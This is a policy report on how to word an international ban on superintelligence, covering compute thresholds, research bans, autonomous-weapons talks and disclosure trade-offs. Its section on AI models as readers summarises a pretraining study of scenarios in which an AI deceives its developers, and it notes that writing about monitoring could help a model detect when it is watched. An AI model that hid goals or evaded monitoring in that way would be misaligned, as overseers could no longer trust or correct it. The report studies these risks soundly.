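Lawyers can object that an outcome definition fits badly with a basic principle of criminal law, that people should be able to tell in advance whether an act is illegal. A developer cannot look up whether a planned model could destroy humanity. An inspector cannot safely find out by experiment, and a court that waited for conclusive proof might have to wait until the catastrophe happened. The problem is especially serious when the penalty is life imprisonment, as in ControlAI's bill.

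Supporters of such definitions can reply that naming the outcome explains the ban's purpose, while other clauses supply the test. Under MIRI's draft, developers who train an AI without authorisation and exceed the agreement's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An inspector then has to prove only that they lacked authorisation and exceeded a limit.

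This makes the rule workable but may be unfair. It would treat a company that miscounted its computing power as if it had tried to build something that could kill everyone. That may be tolerable between states, where the purpose is to trigger an inspection or a diplomatic response. It would be better for criminal law to make exceeding the limit an offence in its own right, with a heavier penalty if prosecutors also prove what the developer intended.

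Another reply is that law already defines some dangerous things by their effects. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines toxic chemicals this way, and people generally understand the definition. But the comparison is imperfect because chemists can safely test how poisonous a substance is by using a tiny amount in a laboratory, while nobody has an equally safe way to measure whether an AI could destroy humanity.

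Drafters could instead refer to the builder's intention, as in the ban on lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. MIRI's researchers considered that example and found it too weak for their purpose because it would not prevent someone from building a banned system by accident. Their draft therefore also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, whatever the builder intended.

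An outcome definition is hard to evade, which is the best argument for it. MIRI's researchers worry that a ban limited to machine learning, the method behind today's leading models, would encourage developers to look for a method outside the definition. A ban on any AI system that could destroy humanity would cover those other methods too. An outcome definition belongs in a treaty's opening article, where it can state the purpose and cover unforeseen methods, but inspectors and courts need something they can measure.

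### Computing power

For that purpose, MIRI's draft uses the amount of computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding two numbers.

| Training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²² FLOP but within those limits | Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve it in writing |
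| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Computation is easier to measure, because an inspector can estimate the total from the number of chips a developer has, their speed and how long they have been running. By the draft's figures, 16 H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. This is one reason the draft lets people keep clusters of that size outside monitored facilities.

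The limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum for a new model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that maximum. Many of them can be downloaded, so an agreement could not remove them from circulation. Further training has a lower maximum, which is meant to stop people from greatly improving these models.

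The draft also allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including some runs above the maximum. Officials would have to decide whether a large model labelled "medical" was really a general one, so even a numerical rule depends partly on judging a model's purpose.

A would-be builder learns little from these numbers, because every serious developer knows that more computation tends to produce more capable models. A precise threshold could encourage a race if readers took it as an expert estimate of where superintelligence begins, but MIRI's researchers say that nobody knows what scale would be dangerous and that they chose low limits for that reason. A treaty that included this explanation would give a confident front-runner less reason to read the threshold as such an estimate.

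Better algorithms will weaken these limits, as they would limits on chips. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. The same research attributes a roughly sevenfold reduction in computation to a single design, the transformer, which most current language models use.

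A second gap is that the limits apply to training an AI, not to running one that already exists. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers thought existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by doing research themselves. They warned that once models could automate a substantial part of AI development, an agreement would also have to control how people ran them. Sanders and Casar believe models had reached that point by September 2026. If they are right, counting the computation used in training is no longer enough. Inspectors would also need to know what models are working on, which would be much more intrusive and would require a description of forbidden work.

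### Lines of research

Both versions of MIRI's draft restrict research to try to stop better methods from undermining the limits. *Article VIII*, the version on the book's website, begins with "improvements to the methods used to create frontier models" that make them more capable or efficient. It also covers training spread across many places or suited to consumer hardware, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, better ways of manufacturing AI chips, and better chip designs.

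The most capable developers can learn little from this list about which research is promising. They already employ large teams to improve training methods and chips, and a ban on such broad areas does not help them choose their next experiment. In the simple model's terms, nearly all of them already have the idea.

The list could be more useful to a small group without a large data centre. The entry on consumer hardware shows where the drafters think someone might get round the controls on chips. The corresponding entry in the November 2025 version is even more explicit, since it includes training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". Researchers have worked openly on such training for years, so this is an attention hazard that points to an already public idea, but it would reach the people with the most reason to use it.

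The entry on approaches beyond machine learning is too vague to reveal much. The notes accompanying the November 2025 draft reveal more. They name several alternatives, including brain-inspired AI, and explain that other approaches would probably need far less computing power and that the agreement would not be robust if one succeeded. This explanation would help someone trying to get around the treaty more than the list would. A final treaty could omit such notes, just as the Pentagon withheld its reasons for listing each military technology, but campaigners can't withhold their reasons as easily while they are still trying to persuade people that the restrictions are necessary.

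The November 2025 version of the research ban is narrower. It applies only to work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it expressly permits research on specific applications such as drug discovery. This protects more useful science, but it makes it harder for honest researchers to know whether their work is banned. Someone who finds a way to train language models 20% more cheaply could not tell from the text whether the saving was large enough to be a material advance.

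The categories therefore need interpreting, and the draft gives this job to a Research Controls division, to which each member state sends a representative. The division would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work, which must stop. It could also change the definitions as the science developed.

The thirty-day emergency power to change the size of monitored clusters also applies to these categories. A longer change would need approval from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto. In practice, the two governments with the most advanced AI industries would ultimately decide which research was too dangerous to allow.

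If the division moved a technique from controlled to prohibited, readers would learn that experts had examined it and thought it might work. A series of such rulings could become a better guide to the most promising research than the original list, and would be more up to date than any treaty text. Article VIII does not specify whether the division must publish its rulings.

*Article IX*, also on the book's website, suggests a more discreet approach, in which each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and tell them which categories were restricted. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. An agency could plausibly brief most of them in private, but not the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences or the millions with some technical knowledge. The restrictions would also need to be available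 to anyone who could be imprisoned for breaking them.

Confidential reporting would also risk spreading dangerous discoveries. Article IX would have researchers report accidental discoveries through a secure channel to the Research Controls division. Under the November 2025 draft, the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A breakthrough that a cautious researcher reported to contain it would then reach the two states best able to exploit it. Sharing it with both at once would at least prevent either from gaining a secret lead, and each needs information to trust that the other is complying. But for the most dangerous findings, inspectors could confirm to both states that the work had stopped without revealing the method.

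Inspectors would find a research ban much harder to apply than a limit on computation, because they could not detect work on a new algorithm from a data centre's electricity bill. Article IX proposes interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. These measures could probably uncover a large project, but MIRI's researchers concede that a small one might involve only a few people and commonly available hardware.

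The November 2025 draft also includes an official list of permitted techniques, which reveals less than a list of banned research. Training runs that need approval may use only the techniques on the list, and inspectors check the developer's code against it. A missing technique might be dangerous, untested or unknown to the officials, so a reader learns very little from its absence. Removing a technique later would be more conspicuous. The list would also delay harmless new methods until somebody approved them, and it works only when a developer submits to inspection. Even so, it gives inspectors a definite rule without ranking the most promising forbidden ideas.

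### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

States have been discussing autonomous weapons since November 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also bans blinding lasers. Much of the argument has been about what counts as an autonomous weapon. A July 2024 draft, which the campaign group Article 36 reproduced in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), described a weapon system that, once someone has activated it, "can select and engage a target" without further intervention.

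The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) negotiates the *Rolling text* (2025). By December 2025, the text referred instead to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target.

Small changes in wording like these can move a weapon in or out of the class. The word "combination" makes it harder to argue that a drone is exempt because its targeting software runs on a separate computer. The word "identify" could have the opposite effect, since the maker of a crude weapon that fires at anything warm might claim it does not identify its targets.

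Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records a dispute over the word "lethal." Opponents of the word argued that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people or destroy objects. The chair kept the word but added that a weapon still counts even if its use kills nobody. States could therefore keep the familiar name without accepting the limit it seemed to imply.

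By August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered the definition good enough for treaty negotiations. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls the definition "workable and principled" and urges states not to weaken it. The definition describes a capability, but the draft's main prohibitions concern use. One would forbid states from using an autonomous weapon if they could not anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require.

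The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It wanted to restore a provision from earlier drafts that allowed autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, becomes a lawful target while it is carrying soldiers, but it may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

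Compliance with these additions would be easier to check than compliance with the general rule about effects, because an inspector could examine what a weapon is programmed to recognise, whereas its effects depend on where and when a commander releases it. But a software update could add people to the weapon's targets after an inspection, so a single inspection could not ensure continued compliance.

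This wording teaches would-be builders little. Militaries were developing autonomous weapons throughout the talks, and activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflicts, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC fears that armed groups and criminals will acquire such weapons too, but they are more likely to copy a drone they have seen used in war than to work from a definition written at the Geneva talks.

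On 21 November 2026, the talks failed to produce a mandate for treaty negotiations. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The definition was not the main reason for the failure. In place of a negotiating mandate, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reports that the experts have 2027 and 2028 to do this, and that states will not decide whether the result is binding until the drafting is finished.

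Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Because the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, either country could have blocked a treaty that all the others wanted. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward". That description is generous, because the result only permits further drafting of a text that may never bind anyone, though it does preserve years of work on the wording.

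### Superintelligence at the United Nations

As of early December 2026, no UN body is known to have begun negotiating a ban on superintelligence. The new Geneva mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons. The Global Call's deadline for an international agreement on red lines was then less than a month away.

MIRI's draft would start with the United States and China and add other countries later, avoiding the consensus rule that weakened the Geneva mandate. But both countries would still have a veto, and MIRI's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that neither was worried enough to agree to a halt.

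If negotiations begin, diplomats will find few national laws to copy for the most dangerous capabilities. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments could strengthen their own rules before diplomats agree on which capabilities to prohibit, for example by giving the institutes that test AI models the power to act on their findings. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the study with such an institute, only the European Union has given it that power.

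## How AI developers and AI models have responded to warnings

People have been warning about superintelligence for decades, and some of those who listened went on to build advanced AI. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested that the warnings sped up the race to build it, writing on 3 February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky is a self-taught researcher who, according to TIME, had by then spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI could kill everyone.

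The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces Altman's reasons. He wrote that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few respectable people took AGI seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

Altman was not a neutral witness. Yudkowsky had publicly criticised him two months earlier, and the head of an AI company benefits if his best-known critic shares the responsibility. Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), an article reposted on a blog, describes this as possible trolling and reports that Yudkowsky cried alone at night after OpenAI was created. Still, other accounts and emails from the period support parts of what Altman wrote.

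### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Yudkowsky hosted an annual AI conference funded by the investor Peter Thiel. According to a passage reproduced by LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing. Business Insider, retelling a New York Times account, reports that Hassabis prepared for a year to meet Thiel at a party. Knowing that Thiel loved chess, he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

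These accounts support Altman's claim about DeepMind's funding, but Hassabis already had the idea of AGI. He needed money, and he met someone who had it at a conference organised by a person worried about AI.

Some retellings exaggerate how much worried investors contributed to DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded a lot of AI safety work, responded to a post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* by saying that his fund had missed the first round. It invested in the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

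### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Altman's emails are better evidence about OpenAI because he wrote them before the company existed. On 25 May 2015, he told Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before.

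The fuller text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows that Altman then proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran. He hoped to recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn start-up pay. In another email, sent in November and since published by OpenAI, he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI announced itself a month later.

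Like al-Zawahiri's message about germ weapons, the May email records private reasoning from just before a project began. It more closely matches the case treaty drafters should fear most, because Altman and Musk had the money and contacts to act. But Altman had considered stopping AI and decided nobody could. The danger became a reason to build only when he combined it with that belief and his distrust of Google. The email also doesn't mention Yudkowsky, and Altman might have started an AI company anyway. Because Musk was worried about AI, Altman had a reason to present the project as a public service.

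Fear of rivals continued after OpenAI was founded. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if DeepMind won, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that the following year, OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman expressed the same worry about Musk, telling him that the structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

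The record also shows ordinary business motives. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, Altman favoured a course of action partly because it would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison quotes the email, which was an exhibit in the 2026 trial between Musk and Altman.

### Why a warning can be a reason to build

A game in Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, helps to explain how a person could believe the warnings and still start an AI company. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs one unit. If only one player builds, that player takes the other's ten units, but if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and both players lose ten. A player can expect these results on average:

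| | The rival builds | The rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| The player builds | −6 | −1 |
| The player does not build | −10 | 0 |

At this level of risk, each player does best by copying the other. With the same payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Between those levels, the best choice depends on what the rival does.

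Altman's email assumed that somebody would build AI regardless, which makes building the better choice in this game at any risk below 90%. If he had expected Google to stop, building would have been the better choice only at a risk below 45%. Grace made up the payoffs, so the percentages don't apply outside the game, but the gap between them shows how much the choice depends on expectations about rivals. A warning may therefore lead more people to compete if it persuades them that AI is dangerous but leaves them sure that nobody can stop it from being built. A ban that developers expect others to obey would make this less likely.

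The early warnings did not come with a ban. Grace caricatures the conversation among worried researchers as a proposal to prevent disaster by first building a "godlike super-AI of perfect goodness". The researchers worked on that for about fifteen years before many of them seriously considered asking people to stop. They drew attention to AI's enormous power and often recommended building it, with no penalties or inspections to deter anyone, so this history is a poor guide to what a treaty would do.

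### What would have happened without the warnings

Researchers had been trying to build thinking machines since the 1950s, long before Yudkowsky wrote about them. Google and other companies were making money from machine learning, and graphics chips improved for video games turned out to be very good for training neural networks. All of this would have drawn talented people to AI without any talk of extinction. Competition has since become a strong motive too. In June 2026 Hassabis described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, along with geopolitical rivalry, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

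Yudkowsky has doubted that any one company matters much. Grace quotes his guess that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Elsewhere he argued that suitable chips were everywhere and that published algorithms kept improving. If he is right, the warnings that helped DeepMind and OpenAI get started may not have brought dangerous AI forward by much. But his guess was about companies near the end of a race, and early support may matter more.

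Grace argues that valuable technologies can go undeveloped for a decade until someone backs them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If AGI was as neglected in 2010 as Altman claims, a few early enthusiasts with money could have had a large effect.

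The warnings probably helped some companies start sooner. Without them, much of the money would probably have arrived some years later, once neural networks had proved commercially useful, and it might have gone to less cautious people. Nobody can reliably estimate how long the delay would have been.

Whatever the effect was, a treaty is unlikely to have the same effect on the same readers. In the simple model, k was low in 2010 but is now close to 1 among large AI companies and major governments.

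### Safety research and the campaign for a ban

The same warnings also created much of the opposition to superintelligence. TIME calls Yudkowsky one of the founders of AI alignment, the field of making AI systems do what their creators intend. He also co-founded MIRI, whose draft treaty would ban superintelligence. Grace credits Yudkowsky and Bostrom with persuading her and many others to worry. She cites surveys in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%. By December 2026, Senator Sanders was calling AI a "national emergency" and urging Congress to ban superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

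Defenders of the warnings can argue that silence would have left the world with powerful AI and very few people prepared for it. This is a good argument if the warnings brought safety research forward by more than they brought dangerous AI forward. Suppose, for illustration, that without the warnings safety research would have begun in 2020 and dangerous AI would have arrived in 2035. If the warnings moved the start of safety research to 2005 and the arrival of dangerous AI to 2030, researchers would have 25 years to prepare instead of 15.

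Those extra years may be worth less than they sound, because early researchers had no advanced systems to study. Some of the people the warnings persuaded also went to work on making AI more capable. Grace notes that several were running AI companies, and takes this as a sign that the field's leaders could be open to arguments for slowing down. It could equally be a sign that accepting the danger does little to deter ambitious people who expect to handle it better than their rivals.

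### How "superintelligence" became a brand

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, people mainly associated the word with a hypothetical danger. In 2024, Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In 2025, Meta gathered its AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, still uses the word as a warning too. According to Giella, he recently wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than people in every field.

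The US government adopted the term "super intelligence" in September 2026. On 19 September, President Trump asked his social media followers to choose a new name for artificial intelligence from "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence (Morales, 2026, *Trump Polls Public on Renaming Artificial Intelligence*). Three days later, he told the UN General Assembly that American documents would use "super intelligence" and that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'*). Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, writes that Trump objected to "artificial" because it made the technology sound fake, and describes the new name as borrowed from AI laboratories.

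An executive order on 29 September made the change from "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" official for the executive branch. The order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

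This is mostly a change of vocabulary. Sutskever and Meta were developing advanced AI before they put "superintelligence" in a name, and Trump's poll suggests that he wanted a grander adjective and did not mind which. Nothing in the order suggests that the word has had an advertising effect. Trump was already talking about AI as a race before the government announced on its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, that the country is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it. Several of the programmes on the site began under the older name.

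The episode does show that a frightening name can stop frightening people. Campaigners chose a word that stressed how powerful the technology would be, but power attracts companies and presidents. The White House uses the same word in a competition for schoolchildren, which makes it harder to stigmatize.

The executive order's use of "Super Intelligence" for all AI makes a ban easier to misunderstand, because banning Super Intelligence would then mean banning every AI system, including spam filters. Some officials have refused to adopt the new usage. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu said that from next year Congress would reserve "SI" for models close to or above "the high bar of super intelligence". A treaty that used the term would need to define it, and its supporters would have to keep explaining that their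 definition differed from the president's.

### AI models as readers

Only people read earlier weapons treaties, but an AI treaty and the arguments about it would probably also end up in the text that developers use to train AI models. Large language models learn by predicting text, much of it from the internet. Some researchers worry that a model trained on many descriptions of AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown will learn that AI systems behave this way, and do the same.

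Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, which makes them far smaller than leading models. The researchers gave every model about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words, and varied only the material about AI:

- One model received ordinary text.
- A second received text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI.
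- A third received ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of invented documents in which AI systems misbehave.
- A fourth received ordinary text plus the same amount about AI systems that behave well under pressure.

The invented documents imitated news articles, research papers, textbooks and science fiction. The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its own successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. One set of scenarios, taken from articles, covered situations like those in the documents. A second set, based on textbooks, tested whether any effect spread to situations the documents had not covered.

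| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of misbehaviour raised the share of bad choices by only six percentage points, from 45% to 51%, and only in situations like those in the stories. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Removing discussion of AI gave better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. However, the filter removed nearly everything about AI, as well as unfriendly descriptions of other intelligent non-human beings, so the result can't show that warnings were responsible.

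Descriptions of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which also appeared on the textbook questions. Many of these documents describe an AI considering a harmful act and rejecting it. Describing a forbidden act therefore did not make the models choose it when the same document showed an AI refusing.

After this first stage, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before they release it. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training and then told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

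The model that had read about misbehaviour ended up slightly better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a model may be easier to correct if it has already learned what bad behaviour looks like. But when they added the stories of misbehaviour late in the first stage of training, some of the harm lasted through the later training.

The results are weak evidence that a leading model would become dangerous because it had read a warning. The models chose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat each training run to measure chance variation, and they used simpler safety training than leading companies do. The results still give developers a reason to add examples of good behaviour, which lowered average scores on tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

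A treaty would add very little text by comparison. A 15,000-word treaty is roughly 20,000 tokens, and the experiment added about 275,000 times as much. If a thousand websites reproduced the treaty in full and a developer kept every copy, the total would be 20 million tokens, less than half a percent of what the experiment added. The filter flagged about 46 billion tokens in the main training text, so those copies would increase the existing discussion of AI by about 0.04%.

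News and fiction about a treaty could add much more text than the treaty itself, though people already write a great deal about dangerous AI without one. Tice and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a fixed amount of text could influence a model of any size, so the share of the training text may not be what matters. Unlike the invented documents, a treaty mostly states what people must not build and seldom describes an AI doing anything.

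Technical annexes are a more realistic concern. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model tell when someone is watching, and that developers may still need to filter it out. A treaty that published its inspectors' test questions could cause a similar problem, because a model trained on them might pass without being safe.

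## Deciding whether to name a capability, and in how much detail

Drafters who worry about advertising a capability have options between describing it fully and leaving it out. They can name it but keep the test for it private, or ban a whole field without singling out anything in it. The right choice depends mainly on who will read the treaty and what they already know, and drafters can investigate both before writing.

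### What to find out before drafting

The decision depends most on how many capable actors already have the idea. Nobody can count them exactly, but research papers, patents and job advertisements offer some evidence, and intelligence agencies may know of secret work. Drafters could also ask outside experts to list the dangerous capabilities they expect AI to develop, without revealing which ones the drafters fear. If most of the lists include the capability, naming it will tell capable actors little. The Nth Country Experiment tested nuclear secrecy in a similar way. But experts think of more than hobbyists do, so their lists are a better guide to what a large company knows than a small group.

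Drafters shouldn't rely on their own sense of what is common knowledge. People who have discussed a danger with colleagues for months easily forget how few others have heard of it.

If few actors have the idea, the drafters need to estimate how soon others will reach it unaided, because not naming it can only delay them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped work, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates are about building leading models, not having ideas, but they suggest that no developer has a long head start, so the delay in AI may be short.

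A delay helps only if somebody uses it, for example to repair vulnerable software or train inspectors. MIRI's researchers argue that advanced chips will spread during a delay, making them harder to track, and that states may begin to build secret data centres. A drafter who waits for an idea to become common knowledge might therefore wait too long.

The next question is whether there is a chokepoint. If there is, the treaty can be as brief about the forbidden thing as the NPT is. Drafters can also use the chokepoint to decide which details to leave out. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can substitute for other resources, and is particularly hazardous when it replaces one that a malicious group lacks. If a shortage of chips holds a group back, a hint about how to manage with fewer is among the worst things a treaty could publish. A detail that helps only people who already have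 a huge data centre is much safer.

Drafters then need to work out who must know what for the ban to work. A developer has to know whether a planned project is legal, and a court needs a rule that was public before the accused broke it. An inspector needs a test for violations, and only this test can stay private. In sport, for example, athletes have to know which drugs are banned but not how laboratories detect them.

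Honest researchers may need the most detail about what a ban covers. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* asks whether a ban on publishing AI research would cover safety research that might also make AI more capable. Its example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said in 2023 that he supported such work but thought researchers should keep it private if it could make AI much more capable. A vague ban could deter these researchers from useful projects. Drafters can help them by describing permitted work in detail, which usually reveals less than describing forbidden work.

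Finally, drafters should ask whether the forbidden thing would endanger its builder along with everyone else or give the builder an advantage over them. In the first case, drafters should explain the danger in the treaty, because the explanation weakens the motive to build it. In the second, a dramatic account of its power may attract people who would want to build it. Mirror bacteria seem to belong to the first case and nuclear weapons to the second. People disagree about which case superintelligence belongs to.

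### Comparing three options

The simple model from earlier in the report can show how much the first of these facts matters. Suppose there are 50 capable actors (N = 50), each with a 10% chance of an attempt once they have the idea (t = 0.1). The drafters can choose between three options:

- Full specification describes the capability precisely. Everyone gets the idea (k' = 1), but the ban is easy to enforce, so it cuts the chance of an attempt by 40% after allowing for any added appeal (v × d = 0.6).
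- General wording gives the idea to fewer people but is harder to enforce, so it cuts the chance by only 26.5% (v × d = 0.735).
- Silence changes nothing.

General wording raises the share of actors who have the idea from 95% to 96% in one case, and from 5% to 15% in the other.

| Option | Expected attempts if k = 0.95 | Expected attempts if k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Full specification | 3.0 | 3.0 |
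| General wording | 3.5 | 0.55 |
| Silence | 4.75 | 0.25 |

The inputs are invented, so the example shows only how the best option changes with k and does not forecast the number of attempts. Full specification prevents more than a third of the attempts that would follow silence when nearly everyone has the idea. When hardly anyone has it, full specification leads to twelve times as many attempts as silence does, and even general wording leads to more than twice as many as silence.

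Full specification is better than silence once k passes 0.6, meaning that more than 30 of the 50 actors have the idea. General wording can be better than both at intermediate values of k. If its effect on k' changes steadily from one case to the other, silence is best when up to 11 actors have the idea, general wording when 12 to 39 do, and full specification when 40 or more do.

This suggests starting with silence and adding detail as an idea spreads. Suppose the share of actors with the idea starts at 5% and doubles every year. Silence gives the fewest attempts in the first three years, general wording is best in the fourth, and full specification is very slightly better in the fifth, when the share reaches 80%. Drafters cannot take back a published idea, which is a reason to start with less detail when they are unsure of k. But they also have to notice when the idea has spread, which governments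 were slow to do with Novichoks.

The result for general wording depends on enforcement. If a vague ban deters nobody and adds no appeal, v × d is 1, and the ban does more harm than silence whatever the value of k, because it still spreads the idea. This is a concern because many existing AI prohibitions do not specify who would detect a breach.

Drafters might also get most of the deterrence without the publicity. If private tests let inspectors enforce general wording as effectively as a full specification, the expected attempts fall to 2.9 when k = 0.95 and to 0.45 when k = 0.05. That is fewer than under either published option in the table, though silence still leads to the fewest attempts when very few actors have the idea.

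### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar choice about their own discoveries. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they announced that while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings.

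They did urge everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers, and said that the official US standards for it do not have these weaknesses. They are hurrying to replace the cryptography in their own systems by the first half of 2027, which they had expected to finish several years from now.

Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature method, and on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher, and named both. Those attacks did not threaten any system in use, so publishing them gave criminals nothing to exploit. In December the weaknesses affected cryptography that people rely on, and the company published much less.

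Even so, the December statement confirms that the weaknesses exist and are in the mathematics, so a spy agency need not waste time looking for faulty software. It also shows that an AI model can help find them and that two teams succeeded independently. Because the post-quantum standards are safe, a reader can concentrate on older methods. The companies' timetable suggests that the problem is serious but that they do not expect an immediate disaster. Government codebreakers had surely thought of attacking these methods already, so the statement probably gave few capable actors a new idea. In the model's terms, it mainly raised v, because the codebreakers now know that a search can succeed.

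Outsiders had started guessing before the announcement. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) reported speculation that AI companies were hiding results that were too dangerous to publish, partly because AI had recently proved theorems in other areas of mathematics but not in cryptography. Georgy Flyorov had drawn a similar conclusion from missing physics papers in 1942. Cook had doubts, because breaking a code takes a new idea and most AI proofs had confirmed what mathematicians already believed. The doubts were reasonable, but the companies had found something.

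The guesses became more specific on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the country's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It mentioned discoveries by AI companies but did not identify the weak algorithm. Less than a day later, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, suggested an answer in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). He looked at which older methods the agency tolerated for the time being and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for secure connections, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

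Ryan Hurst, who founded Google's service for issuing website certificates, was less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026). He pointed out that the agency's earlier guidance had already preferred the same larger curves and longer keys, so its new list might have looked the same with or without a discovery.

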